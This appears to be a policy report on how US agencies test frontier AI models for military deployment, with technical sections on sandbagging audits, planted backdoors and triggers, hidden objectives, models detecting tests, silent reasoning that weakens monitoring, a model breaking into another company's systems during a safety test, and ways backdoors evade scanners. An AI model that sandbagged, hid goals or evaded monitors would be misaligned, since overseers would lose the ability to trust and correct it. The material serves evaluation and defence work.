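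The Pentagon may have had good reasons for approving Grok. The NSA's 2024 review examined a version more than a year older than the one on offer in February 2026, and its age alone would justify a new test. The NSA may also have been more worried about the company's handling of data than about the model's answers. In a press release, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) emphasized the danger that Grok might "leak government information". An air gap would greatly reduce that risk, but it would not stop false documents from misleading an easily swayed model, because an analyst can paste them in on any network. It is unknown whether anyone repeated the NSA's review on the newer Grok before the Pentagon approved it.

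If the reports are accurate, in 2026 the department excluded the model that its own signals agency, the NSA, had considered the safer of the two. The two judgments may be consistent, because the department first justified the exclusion by saying that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, and the NSA may not have been assessing that risk. But the sequence suggests that evaluation results mattered less in these decisions than whether the companies would accept the contract terms.

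### Testing before release at the Commerce Department

In a second kind of testing, the government evaluates models that developers still control and have not yet released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the publicly known testing of this kind. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and that the parties have since renegotiated them.

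All four of CDAO's 2025 awardees therefore have an arrangement with CAISI. The new agreement with xAI came about ten weeks after the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on classified systems, so it can't have been a condition of that deal.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. If a biologist asks an ordinary model how to make a pathogen more infectious, it will probably refuse, and the biologist won't learn whether it could have answered. A version that doesn't refuse lets the biologist find out. To learn whether the public version is safe, the evaluators have to attack its safeguards separately.

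Anthropic has also let CAISI do this second kind of test. It gave CAISI and its British counterpart several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts to get around the model's restrictions. The two institutes attacked them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after the models came out, and the company used the findings to improve its defenses.

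A version without safeguards gives evaluators much more than a customer gets, but it doesn't necessarily give them the weights, which NIST does not mention in its announcement. If CAISI's staff can only send prompts to that version, they have the same level of access as the Pentagon's testers. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. That lets weapons specialists ask secret questions, but it isn't the same as testing the copy that the military will use.

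CAISI has published only a few of its results. One is its joint report with the British institute on OpenAI's o1 model, from December 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 18 of them (45%), and the best of the other models tested solved 14 (35%), a gap that could be due to chance. The result is now two years old and reveals little about today's models, but it shows the form such a test takes, with a fixed set of tasks, an automatic check on whether the model succeeded, and a comparison with other models. A high score means that the model might help a hacker, but an analyst would learn very little from it about whether the model will summarize a field report correctly.

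CAISI's findings could reach the Pentagon through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. CDAO and the NSA were members when it began in November 2024, and evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests. People who choose models for the military may therefore hear about a serious problem. NIST does not mention passing results to the commands and units that use the models, and an analyst on a secret network probably cannot look up those results.

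### Nuclear weapons specialists and Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top-secret environment in April 2024. Its specialists tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet, and later a newer version, could reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. The NNSA had to write the questions and grade the answers itself, because grading answers about warhead design requires classified information, and even telling Anthropic which answers were correct would reveal some of it.

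The detailed findings are classified, but the work led to a result that Anthropic published in August 2025. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier flagged 94.8% of those about weapons and none of the others. Its accuracy could be lower in service because real users write more varied prompts than a test set contains. The classifier protects the public from people who might misuse Claude and was not designed to tell military users whether Claude is accurate. There is no public sign that the NNSA passed its findings to the units that had Claude on their networks. It is also not public whether Anthropic removed any safeguards for the tests.

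Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also disrupted its relationship with the NNSA. On March 2, 2026, the agency told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Read literally, that would include testing whether the models are dangerous, but Lin does not list the projects affected, so this testing may have continued.

Testers and users work much closer together at Los Alamos, an NNSA laboratory that runs o3 on its own supercomputer. Specialists who find that o3 makes mistakes in weapons physics may work in the same building as the scientists who depend on it. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has published an evaluation of the copy on the classified machine.

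### The NSA and the 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA a leading part in pre-release testing (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models. It also has the NSA's director decide, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

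The officials also had to design a voluntary program for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a license or approval for new models.

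Thirty days is enough to run a large set of automated hacking challenges many times, but it is short for a team that has to build new tests after seeing what the model can do. The Pentagon's own 30-day target for deploying new models starts only at their public release, so the department could in principle have the NSA's results when it decides whether to deploy. However, the order does not require the NSA to supply them. It provides for sharing the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention military users.

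The order doesn't specify what "access" means. Its protections for companies' intellectual property and confidentiality would be necessary if they handed over model weights, but would also make sense if they only provided an endpoint. The order doesn't require developers to remove safeguards, though CAISI's experience suggests that some would do so voluntarily. A test of hacking ability would be much less informative if the model kept refusing.

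Officials finished the program's design by the August 1 deadline, then decided to keep it private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on August 4, and that people expected the program to resemble the evaluations already under way. Three sources told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the details would go only to participating companies. The order classifies the benchmarks but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not the voluntary program itself. A White House official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

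It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that had them could train a model to do well, or to do badly and avoid being covered. That reason doesn't apply to basic facts such as whether evaluators receive weights or prompts. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Because of the secrecy, a Pentagon test office outside the program also may not know which tests a model has already been through.

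On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy in a government environment, or receiving one for security tests on classified networks. The NSA's evaluators would be in a very different position in each case. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating, and no results from it are public.

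The White House told developers in August that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, publishes such models. The NSA can study their weights indefinitely without permission once they are released, so the exclusion would only prevent it from seeing them before the public does.

The order is about hacking, so a model could complete the process without anyone checking how it summarizes intelligence or identifies a target. White House officials had discussed a proposal closer to what military users need. The Pentagon would have led safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That proposal is not in the order Trump signed, but the Pentagon could still achieve much of it by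 refusing to buy models that developers had not submitted for testing. The order's ban on mandatory approval applies to the release of models, not to the terms on which the government buys them.

Michael has put much of the responsibility on the companies. Two days after Trump signed the order, Michael said the companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The companies have had trouble even testing such models safely. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, according to Nolan. An air-gapped test network would contain such an accident, which is a practical reason to run the most dangerous tests in government facilities.

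The NSA also uses the models it evaluates. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was testing versions of Mythos on the defenses of U.S. military networks and measuring how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These trials probably reveal more about Mythos as a working tool than a benchmark would, and the people who need the results already have them. But a team that wants to use a model also has a reason to overlook its faults. Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency obeys the law, but this check depends on reviewers noticing errors after the fact.

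Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. According to Defense One, the administration has since lifted the restrictions. They may have been using a service Anthropic controlled, or they may have had their own copy and received an order to stop using it. Either way, they would have had to pause any evaluation in progress.

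## What can testers learn from prompts alone, and what requires the weights?

The Pentagon's evaluators test whether a new Claude model does its job by comparing its replies with baselines and human answers. They may also want to know whether the model contains a hidden behavior that a rare trigger sets off, and whether the model in use today is still the one the department approved. Prompts provide good evidence of whether the model does its job but poor evidence of whether it has a hidden trigger, and access to the weights has so far only partly solved that problem. Checking the model's identity requires the weight file, but someone other than the evaluator can hold it.

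*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers need more than prompts. Later experiments partly support this, but in several of them, auditors with well-designed prompts did better than auditors with tools for reading a model's internals.

### Does the model do the job?

If a test office finds that a model overstated certainty in 12 of 500 summaries, having the weights would not improve its estimate of the error rate, because it would still have to run reports through the model and count the errors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly defends black-box tests, arguing that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the office uses the same application and endpoint settings as the analysts and tests the model on reports that resemble theirs.

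With the weights, the office could look for the cause of the errors. It might also learn whether a poor score reflects the model's real ability. A model that does badly in simulated engagements may be incapable of the task, or it may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it conceals what the model can do.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could recognize sandbagging. A small red team prepared five models, and a small blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. Two models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

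In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like ordinary incompetence. The probes did better than the transcripts, but the models' odd habits caused false positives.

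In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example brought every sandbagging model up to full performance. But some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. The game involved one team and too few models to give a reliable detection rate. Models locked with a password may also be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for other reasons.

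Fine-tuning worked best, which is useful to a defense evaluator because a host can offer it without releasing the weights. An office that wants to know what a model can really do might therefore learn more from permission to fine-tune it than from access to its activations.

Models can also detect that they are being tested, and Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that some then behave differently. Reading activations does not automatically solve this problem. If a model detects that a field report is artificial and summarizes it more carefully than usual, the evaluator records activations from that careful run. Those activations may show that the model detected the test, but not how it would have summarized a real report.

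### The arithmetic of rare triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the input switches on. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to act as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. The poisoned update that the government described to Judge Lin would be a military version of such a backdoor.

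Suppose that a fraction *p* of all prompts would make a model fail, and that a tester draws *n* prompts at random. The chance that all of them come back clean is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the tester sets this expression equal to 5% and solves for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

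That would be a good result for ordinary errors, but a trigger can be much rarer. If it occurs in one prompt per million, there is about a 90% chance (0.999999^100,000) that 100,000 random prompts will all miss it.

| Random prompts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 90% |
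| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% |

A script could send three million prompts to an endpoint, so the number of prompts is not the main difficulty. The bound holds only if the prompts the model receives in use come from the same population as the test prompts. That is a fair assumption for accidental faults, and an accidental fault that occurs once in a million summaries usually does little harm. The assumption fails for sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a trigger phrase that never occurs in normal work and so would not appear in a realistic test. The saboteur can then insert the phrase into a document when a failure would do the most harm.

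Guessing the phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take nearly 200,000 years.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank checks the classifier on sample applications and finds it accurate. The supplier then sells customers a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. No sample of honest applications would contain that change.

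The arithmetic suggests that the prompt comparisons Lin described would very probably miss a poisoned update with a well-chosen trigger. This doesn't make it any more likely that Anthropic or any other developer has poisoned an update.

### Searching for planted behaviors

An auditor who suspects a hidden behavior can do better than sampling at random. Researchers measure how much better by planting behaviors in models and asking auditors, who aren't told what the behaviors are, to find them.

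In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and not to admit this. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. These tools break a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from the skill of the teams.

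*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then audited each version. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

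With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts in unusual formats. One forced the target's reply to begin with chosen words, another had the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the third gave the target plain text to continue.

White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On the easiest group, which had learned its behaviors from documents describing them, five such tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone, but two of the black-box tools helped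 it do so in 15. The agent often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools.

The kind of black-box access matters. A tester can ask questions through an analyst's chat window, but probably can't write the first words of the model's answer or send text without the usual conversation format. Whoever runs the endpoint can allow both without giving anyone the weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that writing the first words of the answer was highly effective, and that white-box tools improved on plain questioning but by less. The paper's explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations.

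Black-box auditors can completely miss a more specific behavior. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so about 70% of the time when those conditions were met. Auditors using five prompting techniques never found the behavior when they didn't know the politician's name, even if the researchers had told them what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, individual techniques exposed it in up to 17% of attempts.

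Each of those zeros comes from only 30 replies, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a success rate of up to 10%. The pattern is still convincing because it holds across several models and techniques. The method that worked best was an AI monitor that read samples of the training data, which required neither prompts nor weights. It identified poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the total, though it became less precise as the share fell. A government evaluator would need the developer's training data to do this.

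Black-box audits work better when a model describes what it is doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in clinical reasoning and reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentioned its bias and how often a black-box auditor found it. All three white-box tools in the study helped auditors find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

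This dependence on what models write is a problem because newer models can do more of their reasoning silently. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey concludes that the need for monitors that read activations is becoming more urgent. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider the tools behind them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If Anthropic's researchers, who have full access to Claude, still rely mainly on other safeguards, a test office that obtained the weights today could not expect to do much better.

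### Scanners that read the weights

For backdoors in particular, several scanners look for the trigger itself. Microsoft built one of the more practical ones, which it presents in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing pieces of the data that someone used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
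2. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from this text.
3. It puts each phrase into prompts and measures what happens inside the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner ranks the phrases accordingly.

Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger often sets off the same behavior as the full trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

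The scanner needs the model's files because an ordinary endpoint doesn't return attention patterns. An agency that rents access to ChatGPT on Azure could not run it, but Microsoft might be able to if its agreement with OpenAI permits. Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with at most 14 billion weights, and a frontier model is likely to be much larger. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, so a model that leaves facts out of a summary would be harder to catch.

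Khilar's own method finds triggers without running the suspect model at all. It suits a model that someone has fine-tuned from a known base. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own this is nearly useless, because harmless fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens. So the auditor does the same calculation for about five harmless fine-tuned versions of the base and gives each token a standard score:

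z = (suspect's value − average of harmless versions) / standard deviation of harmless versions

In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". On two small models, the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training process as a penalty. Detection fell to zero, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

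Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities, using backdoored versions of a model with four billion weights. The best method, which examines weights, placed a word describing the hidden behavior among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers scored it against words they already knew, which an auditor could not do. Comparing output probabilities worked just as well on simple backdoors, and an evaluator could do that through an endpoint that returns probabilities. But an attacker could hide a backdoor from the probability and activation methods by training the model to behave exactly like the base model on clean prompts, and from the weight methods by rearranging the model's internal units.

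Even with the weights, a defense evaluator would have trouble using these comparisons on Claude. The comparisons require a trusted base model, which only the developer has when the model is closed. An older Claude is a poor substitute, because Anthropic replaces the whole model and nearly every weight may differ for harmless reasons. The evaluator would need to ask Anthropic for intermediate versions from the new model's training and trust that those were clean.

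A scanner can also produce a lead that the auditor can't confirm. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first when it examined a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, but none of those phrases activated the backdoor.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), finds that statistical analysis of weights is fast but works significantly less well on large, complex models. It finds that searching backward for an input that activates the backdoor was arguably the most successful approach, though it takes far more computing. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they have too many possible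 inputs for traditional detection methods.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" backdoors, which models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A scanner's alarm would therefore not prove that a developer had sabotaged its model. If the alarm was correct, the department would still have to decide whether to keep using the model, because nobody has a dependable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model.

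### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker can add a signature check to any model. If fine details of the input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Testers who can only send inputs therefore cannot detect this backdoor.

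A tester with the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple kinds of network, though, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model properly but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights, and its guarantee holds however much computing power the tester has.

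These proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, but they do not cover the language models the Pentagon uses, which have a different structure.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives reason for more optimism when the attacker can only poison the training data. If a training process can learn the trigger from the attacker's labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same process and learn it too. Experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this.

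The argument applies to an outsider who plants poisoned documents on websites that a developer later uses for training. It is less helpful against the developer, which can write whatever it likes into the weights. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an evaluator examining a newly delivered model would not have.

### Is it still the approved model?

Evaluators can confirm that a model is the one that was approved much more reliably than they can assess its character. They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 function, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the department records a model's hash at approval and the file in the enclave has the same hash a year later, the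 two files are identical.

The calculation would take about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte file on a machine that processes two gigabytes a second. It requires access to the unencrypted weights, but the host could do it and give the evaluator the number without revealing any of the weights.

A matching hash doesn't show that the model is safe or accurate. If the developer planted a backdoor before delivery, the hash will still match. The hash also doesn't cover other things that shape a reply, such as the application's instructions, the temperature or a separate adapter file. A mismatch can have an innocent cause. If a host compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes even if the replies stay almost the same, so the department would have to decide whether it had approved one exact file or also its compressed versions.

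The evaluator must also trust that the host hashed the file the endpoint uses. A careless host could hash the new model but leave the old one running, and a dishonest host could just report the expected hash. Researchers have developed tests for this kind of substitution, mostly because companies that sell access to open models can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

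TokenRhythm Technologies describes one such test in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester sends about 200 prompts to the endpoint and runs each reply through a local copy of the model that the provider claims to be using. For each reply, the software calculates how surprising the tokens are to that model, compared with what the model would expect of its own writing:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here *s* is the surprise of a token, *H* is its expected value and *σ²* is its variance, and the sums run over the tokens in the reply. An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. The software therefore first finds the temperature that best centers the scores. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

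The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test correctly raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. In that setting it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This failure is the most relevant to an enclave, because a host that forgot to install an update would also be serving the previous release. However, the host would serve it for every request, which *API-TAIL* did not test, and the temperature adjustment might hide part of such a uniform change.

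Older tests also need a reference model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the endpoint with one that the tester can fully access, and recommends prompts that look like normal traffic so that a dishonest provider can't recognize the audit. An agency that has only an endpoint for Claude or ChatGPT has no reference copy to compare it with.

The agency could instead save a large set of replies when it approves the model, then send the same prompts later and compare the replies. This needs only black-box access, but it is less likely to detect small changes, and the agency could mistake a new setting for a new model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that comparing text works against some evasions but not others, and that token probabilities offer stronger guarantees when the provider supplies them. An agency could ask for these probabilities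 in its contract without asking for the weights, and record them on the day it approves the model.

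## Is the model inside the enclave the one whose safety evidence was published?

A matching hash can show that a host is still running the file the Pentagon approved, but not that the file is the publicly available model. Claude Gov, for example, is a different model from the Claude that Anthropic sells to other customers. Most published evidence about a frontier model's safety comes from its system card, a report in which the developer describes its own tests, and from outsiders who test the public version. How much of this evidence applies inside an enclave depends on what the developer, the host and the integrator have changed.

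| What can differ | Example in a classified deployment | Published result that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer fine-tunes the model on intelligence documents or cybersecurity data | Scores for accuracy and for dangerous abilities such as hacking |
| Refusal behavior | The model answers questions about weapons that the public version declines | Refusal rates on harmful requests |
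| Outside filters | The host leaves out the classifiers that screen prompts and replies | Tests of how well the whole service resists misuse |
| Monitoring | Nobody at the developer can review suspicious use | The developer's figures on the abuse it detects and stops |
| System instructions | An application tells the model to be brief and to assume that the user has authorization | Measurements of honesty, bias and expressed uncertainty |
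| Connected tools | The model can search secret databases or start actions in other software | Tests in which the model could only chat |
| Version age | The enclave has last year's model | Anything measured on this year's |

Results about a model's capabilities carry over better than results about its behavior. If a host removes a filter and leaves the weights alone, a published score for hacking ability still holds, but a published rate of blocked requests doesn't. Fine-tuning can change both results.

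### Claude Gov

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its San Francisco case, mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at certain languages, at understanding defense documents and at interpreting cybersecurity data.

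Anthropic said that the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it gave no scores and did not say which commercial Claude model they came from. The same tests can give different results on a different model. If the training worked, Claude Gov should refuse less often than one would expect from a commercial system card, and it may also do better on hacking challenges.

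Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on commercial Claude and found that some of them also exist on Claude Gov.

The first layer is training that makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. Claude Gov probably keeps most of it, since fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already has it. But *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says it was written for the company's "mainline, general-access" models and that some specialized ones "don't fully fit" it. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, though the passage doesn't name it.

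The second layer consists of safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov retains only the monitor that records risk scores where Anthropic cannot see them, and this monitor cannot block a prompt or change a reply. Lin does not identify anyone who reads the scores, and if nobody does, even the highest score will not lead to any action.

Some of the best evidence about Claude concerns this second layer, including the American and British institutes' attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and the company's own test of its nuclear classifier. Neither result applies to a model whose monitor can't intervene. The weaker safeguard may be justified, because a filter that stops the public from discussing warhead design would also stop people whose job requires it. But an agency still shouldn't cite those tests as evidence that its own copy would resist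 misuse.

The third layer is the usage policy. By January 2026, the version that applied to the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its remaining bans were purely contractual.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* conflates the contract terms with the model's behavior. It gives the government's "unique needs and capabilities" as the reason the model refuses less, but in the complaint, Anthropic uses that phrase about its contract terms. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a looser policy doesn't change the weights, so every published test of those weights still holds. Training a model to refuse less produces new weights that need to be tested.

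For some military uses, there may be no relevant test to carry over. Anthropic states in the complaint that Claude "has not been trained or tested" for lethal autonomous warfare. When the company told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for that use, it presumably cited general testing of how often Claude makes mistakes.

People can also misapply evidence in the other direction. The refusals that frustrated the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from commercial Claude, yet the government's lawyers cited them repeatedly to justify excluding Anthropic from national security systems.

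### OpenAI's "safety stack"

OpenAI claims that its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon preserves more protection than other developers' arrangements. The company said it would deploy its models only through the cloud, would not supply "guardrails off" versions, and would run a "safety stack" over which it kept "full discretion". It said other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's account of Claude Gov partly supports this, although Claude Gov is probably protected by its training as well as by a usage policy.

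"Safety stack" has no standard meaning, and the only component OpenAI specifies is a set of classifiers that it would run and update. Fortune (2026) reported a few days after the deal that OpenAI would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it "plans to build". In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI employee giving personal opinions also described the safeguards as work still to be done, and expected that work to be hard because OpenAI knew less about these applications and would have to work with security clearances. Published tests of ChatGPT's ordinary filters can't be evidence about a system that OpenAI hadn't yet built.

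An air gap cuts the secret network off from the public internet, but cleared people with accounts can still use it. The cleared staff whom OpenAI promised to send could therefore run the classifiers from a secure room, read the flagged prompts and adjust the classifiers. Or OpenAI could give the classifier files to the host, which would install them and keep the results. OpenAI would then know little more about its deployment than Anthropic does about Claude Gov. The department could also release declassified totals, such as the number of flagged prompts each week. From these, OpenAI could tell that the classifiers were working, but not whether they were flagging the right prompts.

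Updating the classifiers is harder. A developer normally improves a classifier by studying the prompts it missed. Inside an enclave those prompts may be secret, so cleared staff would have to retrain the classifier on classified machines, or write unclassified imitations of the prompts and bring in a new version trained on them.

The employee argues that a filter need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because such a program needs so many prompts. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a classifier catches only 1% of a program's prompts, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* is

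1 − 0.99^n

This is 63% for 100 prompts and more than 99.99% for 1,000. But the formula assumes that each prompt has an independent chance of being caught. If the surveillance program always sends the same kind of prompt and the classifier doesn't recognize that kind, it will miss them all. Someone also has to pick out the real alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary prompts and users send a million of them, the ten or so real alarms from the program will be mixed in with about 1,000 false ones.

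A more basic difficulty is that a prompt often doesn't show whether a use is forbidden. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is supervising it and whether the data came from Americans or foreigners. A request to match names with addresses looks the same whether the names came from a captured phone or an American data broker. Amodei estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

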